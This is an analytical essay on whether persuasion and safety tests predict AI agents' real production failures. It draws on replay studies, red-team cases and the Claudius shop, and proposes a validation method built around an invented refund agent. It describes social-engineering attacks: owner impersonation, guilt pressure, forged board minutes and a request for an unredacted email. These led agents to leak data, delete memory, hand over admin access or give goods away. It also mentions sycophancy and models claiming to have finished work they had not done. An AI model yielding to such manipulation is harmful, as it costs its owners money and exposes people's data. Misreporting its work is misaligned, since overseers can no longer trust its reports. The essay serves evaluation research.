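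The simulation's estimate was closer to the real rate than the difficult prompts' estimate in 6 of 9 categories. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). It was stronger (p = 0.006) before the researchers corrected an error that had disadvantaged the difficult prompts. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final result as confirmation. They had converted scores on difficult prompts into production rates by fitting a line to the results of three earlier models. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, that line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4. Converting a persuasion score into a rate would require a similar line, and nobody has published the production data needed to fit one.

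Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own production conversations, so that only the surrounding software differed. Most of the large errors remained. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. So even real conversations can give a badly wrong rate when the tools around the model behave differently. Most persuasion tests use invented conversations and no tools.

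The failure rate being forecast also changes over time. In a typical category, it varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation probably came from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds

Across 60 pairs of category and launch, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That seems hard to reconcile with a method that couldn't predict rates better than simply reusing those from the previous launch.

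This is because failure rates differ so much between categories. For GPT-5.4, the rarest failure occurred 2.2 times per 100,000 replies and the most common 322.3 times. A forecaster who knew only that models invent facts far more often than they praise extremists would get a high correlation. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, and the previous model's rates, without any simulation, correlate at about 0.87.

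Much of the difference in how often harmful replies occur across categories reflects how often people make each kind of request, rather than how well the model resists them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses 90% of requests for sexual content and 90% of requests for violent or extremist content. The expected frequencies of harmful replies still differ by about a factor of ten, because one kind of request is much more common.

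The same caution would apply to a persuasion study that pooled requests for insults, refunds and drug recipes. A high correlation might show only that the test and the production records both contain easy and hard requests. To support a claim about how models rank, the study would have to compare them on the same kind of request.

### What a replay can say about persuasion

A replay of real conversations contains persuasion attempts as often as users made them, unlike invented tests, but it may include too few of the rare ones to measure their effect. If only 10 conversations in a million contain a borderline request with a false claim of authority, a replay of 100,000 will include about one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty of measuring rare events and suggest sampling more of the risky conversations, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

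Their method also regenerates only one reply. Suppose a customer told the shop's old agent that he was a manager, the agent refused, and he then argued for ten messages. The replay gives the new agent that whole argument, including the old agent's refusals. It therefore can't show whether the new agent would have paid at the first message, or whether the customer would have come up with a better story. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they weren't studying persuasion, where each reply shapes the next attempt.

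Another practical problem is that if an agent can pay refunds, replaying its sessions with live tools would send real money. OpenAI avoids this by having another language model imitate the tools. Its researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and asked a model to tell the real sessions from the imitations. When the imitating model had no aids, the imitation passed as the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about as often as guessing would give, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool responses and read-only network services. A shop could do something similar with a copy of its order database.

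### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Few researchers can replay private conversations, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had each of three models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The results correctly predicted which of two models would fail less in production 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimated failure rates were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

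A success rate of 63.9% is clearly better than chance (p = 0.0025), but it would be a weak basis for choosing a supplier because more than one in three comparisons gives the wrong order.

A companion study by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, covered five OpenAI models. WildChat and production rates correlated at 0.65 when all categories were pooled. Model rankings based on those two rates correlated at 0.57 on average within a single category. The within-category figure is more useful for comparing models because differences between categories can't inflate it.

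The six categories most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done, had errors about 37 times larger than the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. WildChat would probably be least reliable as a guide to systems like the refund agent.

Sheahan and Carroll also found close agreement between the replayed chats and Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates long artificial conversations designed to draw out deception and other serious misbehaviour. Eleven models from several companies had scores on both Petri and WildChat, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is about the best evidence available that invented scenarios can rank models the same way ordinary use does.

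It is still not a comparison with production, because OpenAI can't count failures in its competitors' traffic. An OpenAI model also judged the WildChat replies, although a different OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the rankings match, but don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as making things up. The rankings could also match simply because newer models are better at most things, even if the two tests have little else in common.

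Such agreement is not guaranteed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on three tests of agent safety and found that a model near the top of one could be near the bottom of another. Among the first seven models, those better at refusing harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64, but across all 18 the correlation was 0.02. A study that compared persuasion scores with production failures for only seven models could overstate or understate the relationship just as badly.

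### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six AI agents. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine and had an email account, a memory it could edit, access to the chat service Discord, and an owner who controlled it. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

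Much of what the researchers tried was social pressure:

| What somebody other than the owner did | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Blamed it for a privacy breach, said time was short and asked for a list of emails | Sent records of 124 emails, then the text of nine that had nothing to do with the person |
| Complained that it had named them in a public post, and rejected every remedy as too little | Deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server, but refused to delete the whole memory file |
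| Changed their display name to the owner's, in a channel where it already distrusted them | Noticed that the account number was the same and refused |
| Did the same in a new private channel | Deleted its memory files and handed over administrative access |
| Praised its skill and asked it to forge the sender of an email | Refused, even after several new justifications |
| Wrote by email that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts | Refused |

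A persuasion test might well have flagged the impersonation, because most authority tests start a new conversation, which is where the false name worked. But the score would not have shown that the agent could tell the impersonator from its owner when it had a history to check. Shapira and colleagues point out that putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions would partly fix the problem. A developer who saw only a high score on an authority test might instead try to make the agent more suspicious of everyone, including its owner.

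The guilt case is harder to match. Guilt is not one of Cialdini's seven principles, though a series of growing demands resembles the foot-in-the-door technique, which had the largest effect in the Wharton study. A test of that technique might have given a general warning, but it would have scored one later request, and the damage here came from a long series of concessions. The agent also stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute. When the owner said it could stay, it immediately dropped its promise to leave. A test without an owner would not have shown how easily the whole problem could be reversed.

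In another case, pressure may have mattered less than how the request was phrased. An agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but when the person asked for the email itself, the agent sent it unredacted, including the number and bank details. A persuasion test that asked only for the number would have made the agent look safe.

A flattery test might have flagged the forged email as a risk, but the agent refused. One refusal doesn't prove such a test wrong, because agents still refuse some requests even when flattery has a strong effect.

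The cases show that these failures can happen, which Shapira and colleagues say was their aim. They were not estimating failure rates. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one found a version that worked, and the team did not record every failed attempt, so a rate can't be calculated. The cases also can't be used to rank Kimi against Claude, because different people asked the two for different things.

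Even the evidence that these failures can happen has limits. The makers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, advise against giving untrusted people direct access to them. The researchers allowed such access and also gave the agents unrestricted control of the machines they ran on. A company that followed the advice might never see some of these failures, but a shop can't follow it with a refund agent, which has to talk to strangers.

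### The shop agent that gave away its stock

One real system closely resembles the refund agent. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, set up a small office shop run by a version of Claude called Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. In November 2025 the two companies let a newspaper's staff try it.

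The Wall Street Journal reports that Claudius kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. Another made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it had broken the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away, and it was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

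The first version used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second used the newer Sonnet 4.5 and had another agent as its chief executive. The two agents refused to give discounts at first. Then a journalist gave them a forged company document and minutes of an imaginary board meeting suspending the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. The agents discussed the documents, accepted them and made everything free again.

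The made-up rule and the forged minutes are false claims of authority. The first Wharton study had already given anyone who knew of it reason to worry about such claims, but it had used another company's small model and one short message. It couldn't have shown that Sonnet 4.5 would reject simple requests for discounts and then accept a forged document. A quick test of the second version on its first day might well have found no problems.

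Persuasion may not be the whole cause. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals as its context window, the text the model can consider at once, filled up with instructions and conversations. If so, a persuasion test that uses short conversations would miss the problem, while a test that uses long but friendly conversations might find it. Anthropic also told the newspaper that this model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude, so the result does not apply directly to other products.

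### The simulated shop

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business. It designed the original, *Vending-Bench* (2025), to measure whether an agent can keep doing simple tasks sensibly over a long period, because performance often deteriorates. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version in which the agent runs the shop for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. This version adds customers who demand refunds and dishonest suppliers.

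A final balance is easy to score, but it reflects both resistance to pressure and skill at pricing and ordering. An agent could lose $500 to manipulative customers, earn $2,000 more than its rivals by choosing better stock, and come out ahead. The simulation also has no newsroom staff who enjoy inventing new tricks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) cites the limits of simulation as part of the reason for opening a real shop.

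After Anthropic added the chief executive to the real shop, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop all the revenue involved. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. A test that counted only discounts would have recorded a large improvement and missed the increases in refunds and store credits.

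None of these counts is a failure rate, because nobody reports how many of the approvals were wrong.

Anthropic's figures also can't separate the effect of improvements to Claudius from the effect of customers pressing it less. The shop lost money less often as the company introduced newer models, tools and stricter procedures. But Anthropic says its staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which was one reason it brought in the journalists. Ranking the two versions used at the newspaper would be unfair to the second, which faced people who had already had a week's practice.

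Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven such machines, with more than 500 users and six language models. It calls all the agents very sycophantic and says none made a meaningful profit. One offered $50 of credit for $1, and a customer talked it into granting $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent later asked for guidance and cancelled orders from the promotion, so a score based on what it had agreed to would have greatly overstated the loss.

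On most days, users at each site tried several times to fool the agents. Many of these attempts took place at AI companies where people enjoy doing this. Andon Labs acknowledges that this trades some realism for more testing. The failures show what determined customers can do to such an agent, but an ordinary office would probably have far fewer such customers.

### An update that users liked

The third case involved no manipulation. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

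Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

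The trial with real users shows that a realistic test can still miss a failure if it measures the wrong thing. Unlike participants in persuasion tests, these users had their own purposes, but the trial measured whether they liked the replies, and people often like sycophantic ones. OpenAI believes a similar problem arose in the update's training, where adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

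A persuasion test that measures how much a claim of authority raises compliance would have had little to do with the model's flattery. Users didn't have to apply any pressure, and a model that flatters everybody may show no increase in compliance. A sycophancy test would have been more likely to detect the problem, at least if it scored flattery rather than how often the model abandoned its answers. OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company does not report testing the withdrawn version afterwards, so nobody outside it knows whether an existing test would have detected the problem.

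It is also unclear whether deployment simulation would have caught the April failure. The replies would have come from realistic conversations, and a reader might have noticed the flattery. In hindsight, the audit step would have found calculator hacking before the launch of GPT-5.1. The tracked category closest to the April failure is emotional reliance, where a model encourages harmful dependency or manipulates the user. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast this category at a third of its real rate.

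OpenAI's rollback shows that sycophancy can occur in a live system. It also supports a modest ranking of the two versions, because OpenAI judged the update more sycophantic than the version before it, and both had the same large user base. OpenAI didn't publish a count of sycophantic replies for either version, so the rollback can't be used to estimate how often they occurred.

### Which failures people report

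Nobody drew these three cases at random from everything that agents do. A failure becomes a known incident only if it happens, somebody notices it, and somebody decides to publish it. The number of published incidents is roughly

attempts × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports

An invented example shows how far this can mislead:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at manipulation | 10,000 | 200 |
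| Share that succeed | 1% | 10% |
| Successful attempts | 100 | 20 |
| Reported, if 5% become public | 5 | 1 |

Agent A has five times as many published incidents but is ten times harder to manipulate. It may just be more popular.

People are also more likely to report some kinds of failure than others. They will talk about a free PlayStation, but a customer who gets a £15 refund for a scarf he never bought will not tell anyone, and the shop may never notice. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent spectacular failures, although small ones may cost more in total. Companies may also keep quiet about embarrassing failures, though Anthropic invited journalists to find faults and OpenAI's update was visible to anyone who used ChatGPT.

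Selection also affects how we judge tests. Almost any test can look good if we only ask whether it would have flagged known failures. A test that flagged every agent would have "predicted" all three cases. To find out whether a test predicts anything, we also need to know about the agents that it flagged but that caused no trouble, and these are rarely reported. *Agents of Chaos* is unusual in describing some attempts that the agents resisted, but its record of unsuccessful attempts is incomplete.

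Recording every attempt, including the ones that fail, would solve this problem. Andon Labs could have come close to doing this in August 2025, when its staff could still read almost every customer conversation themselves. They could have counted the conversations that contained an attempt to fool the agent, and the attempts that worked, to calculate a failure rate for each of the company's six language models.

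## How to check that a test captures the failure it claims to measure

A company that records every attempt to manipulate its agent can check a persuasion test against those records. The check has seven steps, and the test can fail at any of them:

| Step | Result that counts against the test | Rival explanation that a good result removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define a failure that people can count in the logs | Reviewers often disagree about which cases qualify | The records mix persuasion with software faults |
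| 2. State the claim: existence, ranking or rate | The result misses a threshold set in advance | Somebody picked the claim that fitted the data |
| 3. Write many wordings, each with a matched control | The lift vanishes, or comes from a few wordings | Length, topic, extra turns or one odd sentence caused it |
| 4. Include cases where yielding is correct | Models with good scores also refuse honest people | A good score just means refusing everybody |
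| 5. Check the scorer against people | The scorer misses many failures, or misses more for some models | Scoring errors produced the rate or the ranking |
| 6. Compare with a second method and an unrelated trait | The score tracks the unrelated trait better | The test measures generosity, model size or its own format |
| 7. Freeze a forecast, then count failures | A simple baseline forecasts just as well | The company already knew what the test told it |

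Suppose one supplier runs refund agents for 100 shops, using ten models, each for ten shops. Each shop has 50,000 conversations a month, and one in 1,000 contains a false claim to be a manager, so each model receives about 500 such claims a month. All the numbers about refund agents in this section are invented.

### Defining the failure and the claim

The supplier counts a failure when the agent orders a refund for someone who claims to be a manager, is not on the staff list and is not entitled to the money. Two reviewers separately apply this definition to 200 past payouts and agree on 188. They also find 23 cases in which the agent refused but faulty software paid anyway, which the definition excludes because no persuasion test could have predicted them. The supplier also logs every false claim that the agent refuses.

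*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) sets out six stages, from defining the goal to reporting the results. The goal comes first because it determines how much evidence researchers need to gather in the later stages. If they only want a model to label text, they need to show that its labels are accurate. If they claim that a model has a stable tendency, such as susceptibility to authority, they also need to show that its score stays similar when the test is repeated or reworded, and that the score relates to other measures as expected.

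Lin illustrated the workflow with a plan to study "selfhood" in language models but collected no data. The advice is sensible, but nobody has shown that tests developed this way predict production failures better than other tests.

The supplier could make any of the three claims. For an existence claim, it requires only one wrongful payment command, issued under a shop's real instructions and confirmed by a person. For a ranking claim, it requires a correlation between test scores and production failure rates whose 95% interval excludes zero. For a rate claim, it requires a forecast that is within a factor of two of the real failure rate and closer to it than the last version's rate.

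The ranking claim is in trouble before anyone runs the test, because ten models are so few. The usual way to find the interval for a correlation r across n models is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3) and convert the two results back. If r is 0.6 and n is 10, z is 0.69, give or take 0.74. The interval for the correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the test might rank the models very well or not at all. With 30 models, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.31 to 0.79. More conversations per model would make each score more precise, but they wouldn't replace the missing models.

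The supplier also has to say which result matters most. Testing ten models on seven persuasion principles with three scorers gives 210 results, and about ten would pass the usual 5% significance threshold even if persuasion had no effect. Lin recommends naming one or a few main comparisons in advance and labelling the rest as exploratory.

### Wordings and controls

The supplier collects 60 ways of claiming to be a manager. Half come from real chats, and several people write the rest without seeing how the models respond, so that nobody can keep only the wordings that work. Each wording has a control that matches it in length, topic and number of turns, but in which the customer mentions an irrelevant job.

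For one model, the average lift across 60 wordings is 12 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 16. The standard error is 16/√60, or about 2 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 8 to 16. Length, topic and the number of turns can't explain this lift, and neither can one unusually effective wording. If the supplier had tested only one wording, it could easily have measured a lift of zero or 28 points.

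Lin also suggests varying something that shouldn't matter, such as punctuation or the order of the facts, in both the persuasive prompts and the controls. If the persuasive prompts raise the failure rate over the controls in only one format, the format is part of the cause.

### How many conversations a test really contains

Suppose another model never pays in 3,000 test conversations with someone posing as a manager. If the conversations are independent, the highest failure rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is about 3/3,000, or 100 failures per 100,000 conversations.

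But these 3,000 conversations are 50 repeats of each of the 60 wordings. If a model refuses a wording once, it will probably refuse it again, so the second answer adds little. In the extreme case, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, perfectly correlated answers within a group count as a single observation. The usual correction is

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of repeats per wording and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same wording.

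*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, shows how large the correction for repeated prompts can be. It collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258. The 2,400 answers therefore carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. By the same formula, repeating those prompts any number of times could never provide more information than about 465 independent answers (120/0.258).

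With that correlation, the supplier's 3,000 conversations give about as much information as 220 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 100 to about 1,400 per 100,000. If all 50 answers to a wording were always the same, the bound would be about 4,900. Testing 600 wordings five times each would also take 3,000 conversations, but would give as much information as nearly 1,500 independent ones.

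The supplier also can't estimate the correlation from a run without failures, because every result is the same. It has to use an estimate from models that sometimes failed on the same wordings. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent trials gives only a rough answer, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

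Researchers also need to say what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful results for four prompts, but didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. A user receives one reply, so the count of prompts doesn't show how often a user would receive a harmful one.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than putting a limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 independent prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 0.5% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time.

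These bounds hold in production only if the test conversations resemble real ones. Taking half the wordings from real chats helps, though customers will still come up with new ones.

### Customers who deserve the money

Some of the test conversations should end in a payment, so the supplier includes verified managers who are allowed to waive the deadline and customers whose goods arrived broken.

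Suppose one model pays 4% of people who falsely claim to be managers and 35% of verified managers, while another pays 9% and 94%. The first model would score better on a test with only false managers, even though it refuses most of the people entitled to payment. The second is much better at telling the two groups apart, but a shop that loses a lot of money to fraud might still choose the first.

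### Checking the scorer

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a system that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore and is much like the refund agent. Software simulated the customers, a language model judged the conversations, and people then read the transcripts. In one batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the automated pass-or-fail check flagged nothing.

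The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had only three headings, and it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or shopping carts under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check ignored those scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The results come from one company's system, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, the worst misses were defects that showed up only when someone compared several turns, and someone posing as a manager may also build their story over several turns.

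For the refund agent, the payment log shows exactly when the agent issued a command. The supplier needs a language model only to find false claims of rank and decide whether the customer had a right to the money. Reviewers check it on 100 conversations that contain a wrongful payment command and 400 that don't. It flags 80 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 80%, and it leaves 392 of the 400 unflagged, so its specificity is 98%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction:

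true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the scorer flags 6% of conversations with a false manager, the corrected rate is 0.04/0.78, or about 5.1%. If it flags 2%, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many flags. For failures this rare, the supplier should have people confirm every flagged case and read a sample of the rest. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction also can't recover a rate if a company's scorer never flags anything.

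Sharing one set of human labels between models saves money but can reverse the result of a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator in the formula. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. Fiedler also found a comparison in which shared labels gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The supplier therefore needs labels for all ten models, at least until it shows that the scorer makes similar errors on each.

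### Comparing the score with other evidence

An easy first check is to see whether the test can detect a difference that the supplier created on purpose. The supplier can instruct one copy of the agent to believe anyone who claims to be a manager, and another to check the staff list every time. If the test can't tell these two copies apart, it won't be able to distinguish between ten commercial models.

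*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for comparing the safety of models when nobody has labelled the right answers. First, the test must capture the failure it claims to measure. Second, scores must depend more on the model being tested than on the models that question and judge it. Third, scores must stay stable when researchers repeat the test.

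One study checked this by comparing ordinary models with versions whose refusals had been removed, using eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. When the questioner and judge were reasonably capable, a randomly chosen run from an ordinary model outscored one from an altered model at least 89% of the time. The model being tested explained more of the variation in scores (0.52) than the questioner (0.28) or the judge (0.25). These values need not add up to 1.

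The evidence that scores are stable across runs is weaker than it looks. For an ordinary model, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, while an average of nine runs differed by only 0.9. But those nine runs were among the ten, so the two averages had to be close. The average of ten new runs would typically differ from the model's long-run score by closer to 3 points.

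Gautam and colleagues then used 36 scenarios to compare two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, at four sizes. At the largest size, Borealis scored 6 points higher overall and had fewer critical failures, but it had more in the scenarios about language. The researchers say that meeting their three requirements doesn't show that a score reflects real-world safety. Their check also used a deliberately large difference, a weakness it shares with the check for the sycophancy scale.

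The supplier next runs a small version of the multitrait-multimethod test. As a second method, it sends the same false claims in forwarded emails and compares the results with those from the chat test. It also measures how large each model is and how often the model overpays customers who claim no rank, because the chat test shouldn't be measuring either of these.

Across the ten models, the chat scores correlate at 0.75 with the email scores (interval 0.23 to 0.94) and at 0.35 with general overpayment (interval −0.36 to 0.80). A valid test should correlate more strongly with the email scores, as this one does, but the intervals are wide and ten models are too few to establish the difference.

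Model size is harder to deal with because it affects many scores. Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which a model's size influences several underlying abilities, and those abilities, plus some error, produce its test scores. Kearns tried it on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. A standard analysis had found one dominant ability that explained 72% of the shared variation and closely followed size. In Kearns's model, the two largest abilities explained 41% and 36%.

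Adding size may not have caused that change, because Kearns had also replaced straight-line relationships with S-shaped curves. A version with the curves but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%.

Kearns also used the abilities to predict how the best-scoring models would do on a task left out of the analysis. This method had a lower error than an existing one on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one task. None of the tasks concerned safety, and the study had no data from real use, so it doesn't show that this kind of adjustment would improve a forecast of wrongful payouts. It still gives the supplier a good reason to check whether its test predicts payouts among models of similar size.

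### Freezing the forecast

The supplier now has a new model to launch. Its test has ranked earlier models well, but the rates have been far too high:

| Model | Paid false managers in the test | Paid false managers in production |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 4% |
| Second | 60% | 3% |
| Third | 20% | 1% |

The test's ranking is perfect, but every rate it gives is 20 times too high. This can happen if the test uses more convincing stories than most customers do, or leaves out the shops' own instructions. A high correlation doesn't reveal this difference in size, which is also true when comparing laboratory and field effects in psychology. The supplier can divide future scores by 20, but only while the cause of the gap stays the same. If fraudsters learn to tell more convincing stories, for example, the real rate could double without any change in the test scores.

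In the test, the new model pays 40% of those who falsely claim to be managers, so the test-based forecast is 2%. The new model will replace the second model in the table, so the baseline forecast is 3%. Before the launch, the supplier writes down both forecasts, the scorer's instructions, the dates for counting failures and the rule for deciding which forecast was better. Williams and colleagues, for example, counted failures from day 7 to day 21 after launch.

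Over two months, the new model meets 1,000 false managers and pays 24, or 2.4%. The test's forecast is closer, but the 95% interval for the real rate runs from about 1.5% to 3.6%, so it includes both forecasts. A fairer comparison asks how probable the result was under each. The ratio is

(0.02/0.03)²⁴ × (0.98/0.97)⁹⁷⁶ ≈ 1.3

The result was only 1.3 times as probable under the test's forecast as under the baseline, which is almost no evidence that the test was worth running. The supplier would need several launches, or a model whose failure rate changed a lot, to find out whether it was. The supplier should also compare the test with other simple predictors, such as how often each model overpays customers who don't claim any rank.

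### Private logs and rare failures

A researcher who can't see a company's logs can give the company a fixed test and scorer and get back only the number of attempts and failures for each model. An independent reviewer could recount a sample on the company's premises, so the researcher doesn't have to take the numbers on trust.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, though this may matter less than the missing logs. Williams and colleagues' graders used this reasoning to judge some failures. When the researchers hid it from the graders, the typical error of forecasts of those failures based on public chats rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be chance.

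Privacy rules exclude some conversations from a study. The OpenAI study left out temporary chats, business accounts and users who hadn't allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. Its software also removed identifying details, and the researchers published only totals. These steps protect users, but the resulting rates describe only the remaining conversations. People who pose as managers may be especially likely to choose private settings. The supplier can partly check this without reading messages, by comparing refund totals for the included and excluded conversations.

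Even a large replay may miss rare failures, so they need a different approach. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a method that gives each test conversation a continuous risk score, such as the probability of a harmful reply, even if no failure occurs. Researchers then use the highest scores to estimate how bad the worst cases will be in a much larger set of conversations. The supplier could estimate how close the agent came to paying each false manager. The method can go wrong if production contains a rare kind of conversation that the test lacks, such as one involving a forged letter from head office.

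A skilled attacker can also provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustrative example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack doesn't work, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If unsafe models failed on one fixed prompt in 1,000 and safe models on one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. But 100 messages that each build on the model's last reply count as one attempt. This method also requires measuring the attack's success rates on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

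### Models that change too soon

The supplier needed two months to count 24 failures, and a newer model may arrive before a count that long is finished. Lin warns that a validation may not hold for the next version, and that providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Pooling the shops' data speeds up the count. A single shop would see only about 100 false managers in two months, and it could learn very little from two or three payouts.

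The supplier can also validate the test across a series of versions. It keeps the wordings and scorer fixed, notes the exact version and date, and adds each launch to the same record. Leaving two shops on the old model for a month lets the supplier compare both models in the same season. Otherwise, a rise in fraud before Christmas could look like a fault in the new model. Each launch also needs its own count, because even a long record doesn't guarantee that the next version will behave like the others.

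### Forecasts that prevent the failure

A good test may look bad because people act on it. Suppose the supplier tests four models and adds a check of the staff list to the two with the worst scores. The check blocks 90% of wrongful payments:

| Model | Paid in the test | Would have paid in production | Check added | Actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 3.0% | Yes | 0.30% |
| Q | 50% | 2.5% | Yes | 0.25% |
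| R | 20% | 1.0% | No | 1.0% |
| S | 10% | 0.5% | No | 0.5% |

The test perfectly predicted what would have happened without the check. But its scores correlate at about −0.66 with what actually happened, so someone who looked only at the payments might conclude that its predictions were backwards.

This is why the supplier's definition counts payment commands instead of payments. The check can block a payment and still record that the agent tried to send it, so the supplier can find out whether its forecast was right while losing almost nothing.

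Logging commands doesn't solve the problem if the supplier changes the agent itself, for example by telling it to ignore claims of rank. The supplier should then rerun the test on the changed agent and freeze a new forecast. To learn whether the old forecast was right, it could introduce the change in a randomly chosen half of the shops and in the rest a month later. This delay is reasonable when a failure costs £15. If a failure could cause serious harm, such as an injury, the supplier should fix every copy at once and study the old version only in simulation.

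Some models never launch because they score too badly on the test. Those that do launch have more similar scores, which makes the test look less accurate. If the true correlation between test and production results is 0.6 and the supplier launches only the better-scoring half of a large group of models, the correlation among launched models will be about 0.41, assuming scores are roughly bell-shaped. Running the rejected models on past conversations would recover some of the missing evidence, though it wouldn't come from live customers.

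A fix can also improve the score without preventing the failure. If developers train the agent to refuse the 60 test wordings, it may still pay a customer who uses a different one. The supplier can check for this by giving developers only 30 of the wordings and keeping the rest secret. If the lift falls to 2 points on the wordings developers saw but stays at 12 on the others, the agent has learned to refuse only the wordings used in training.
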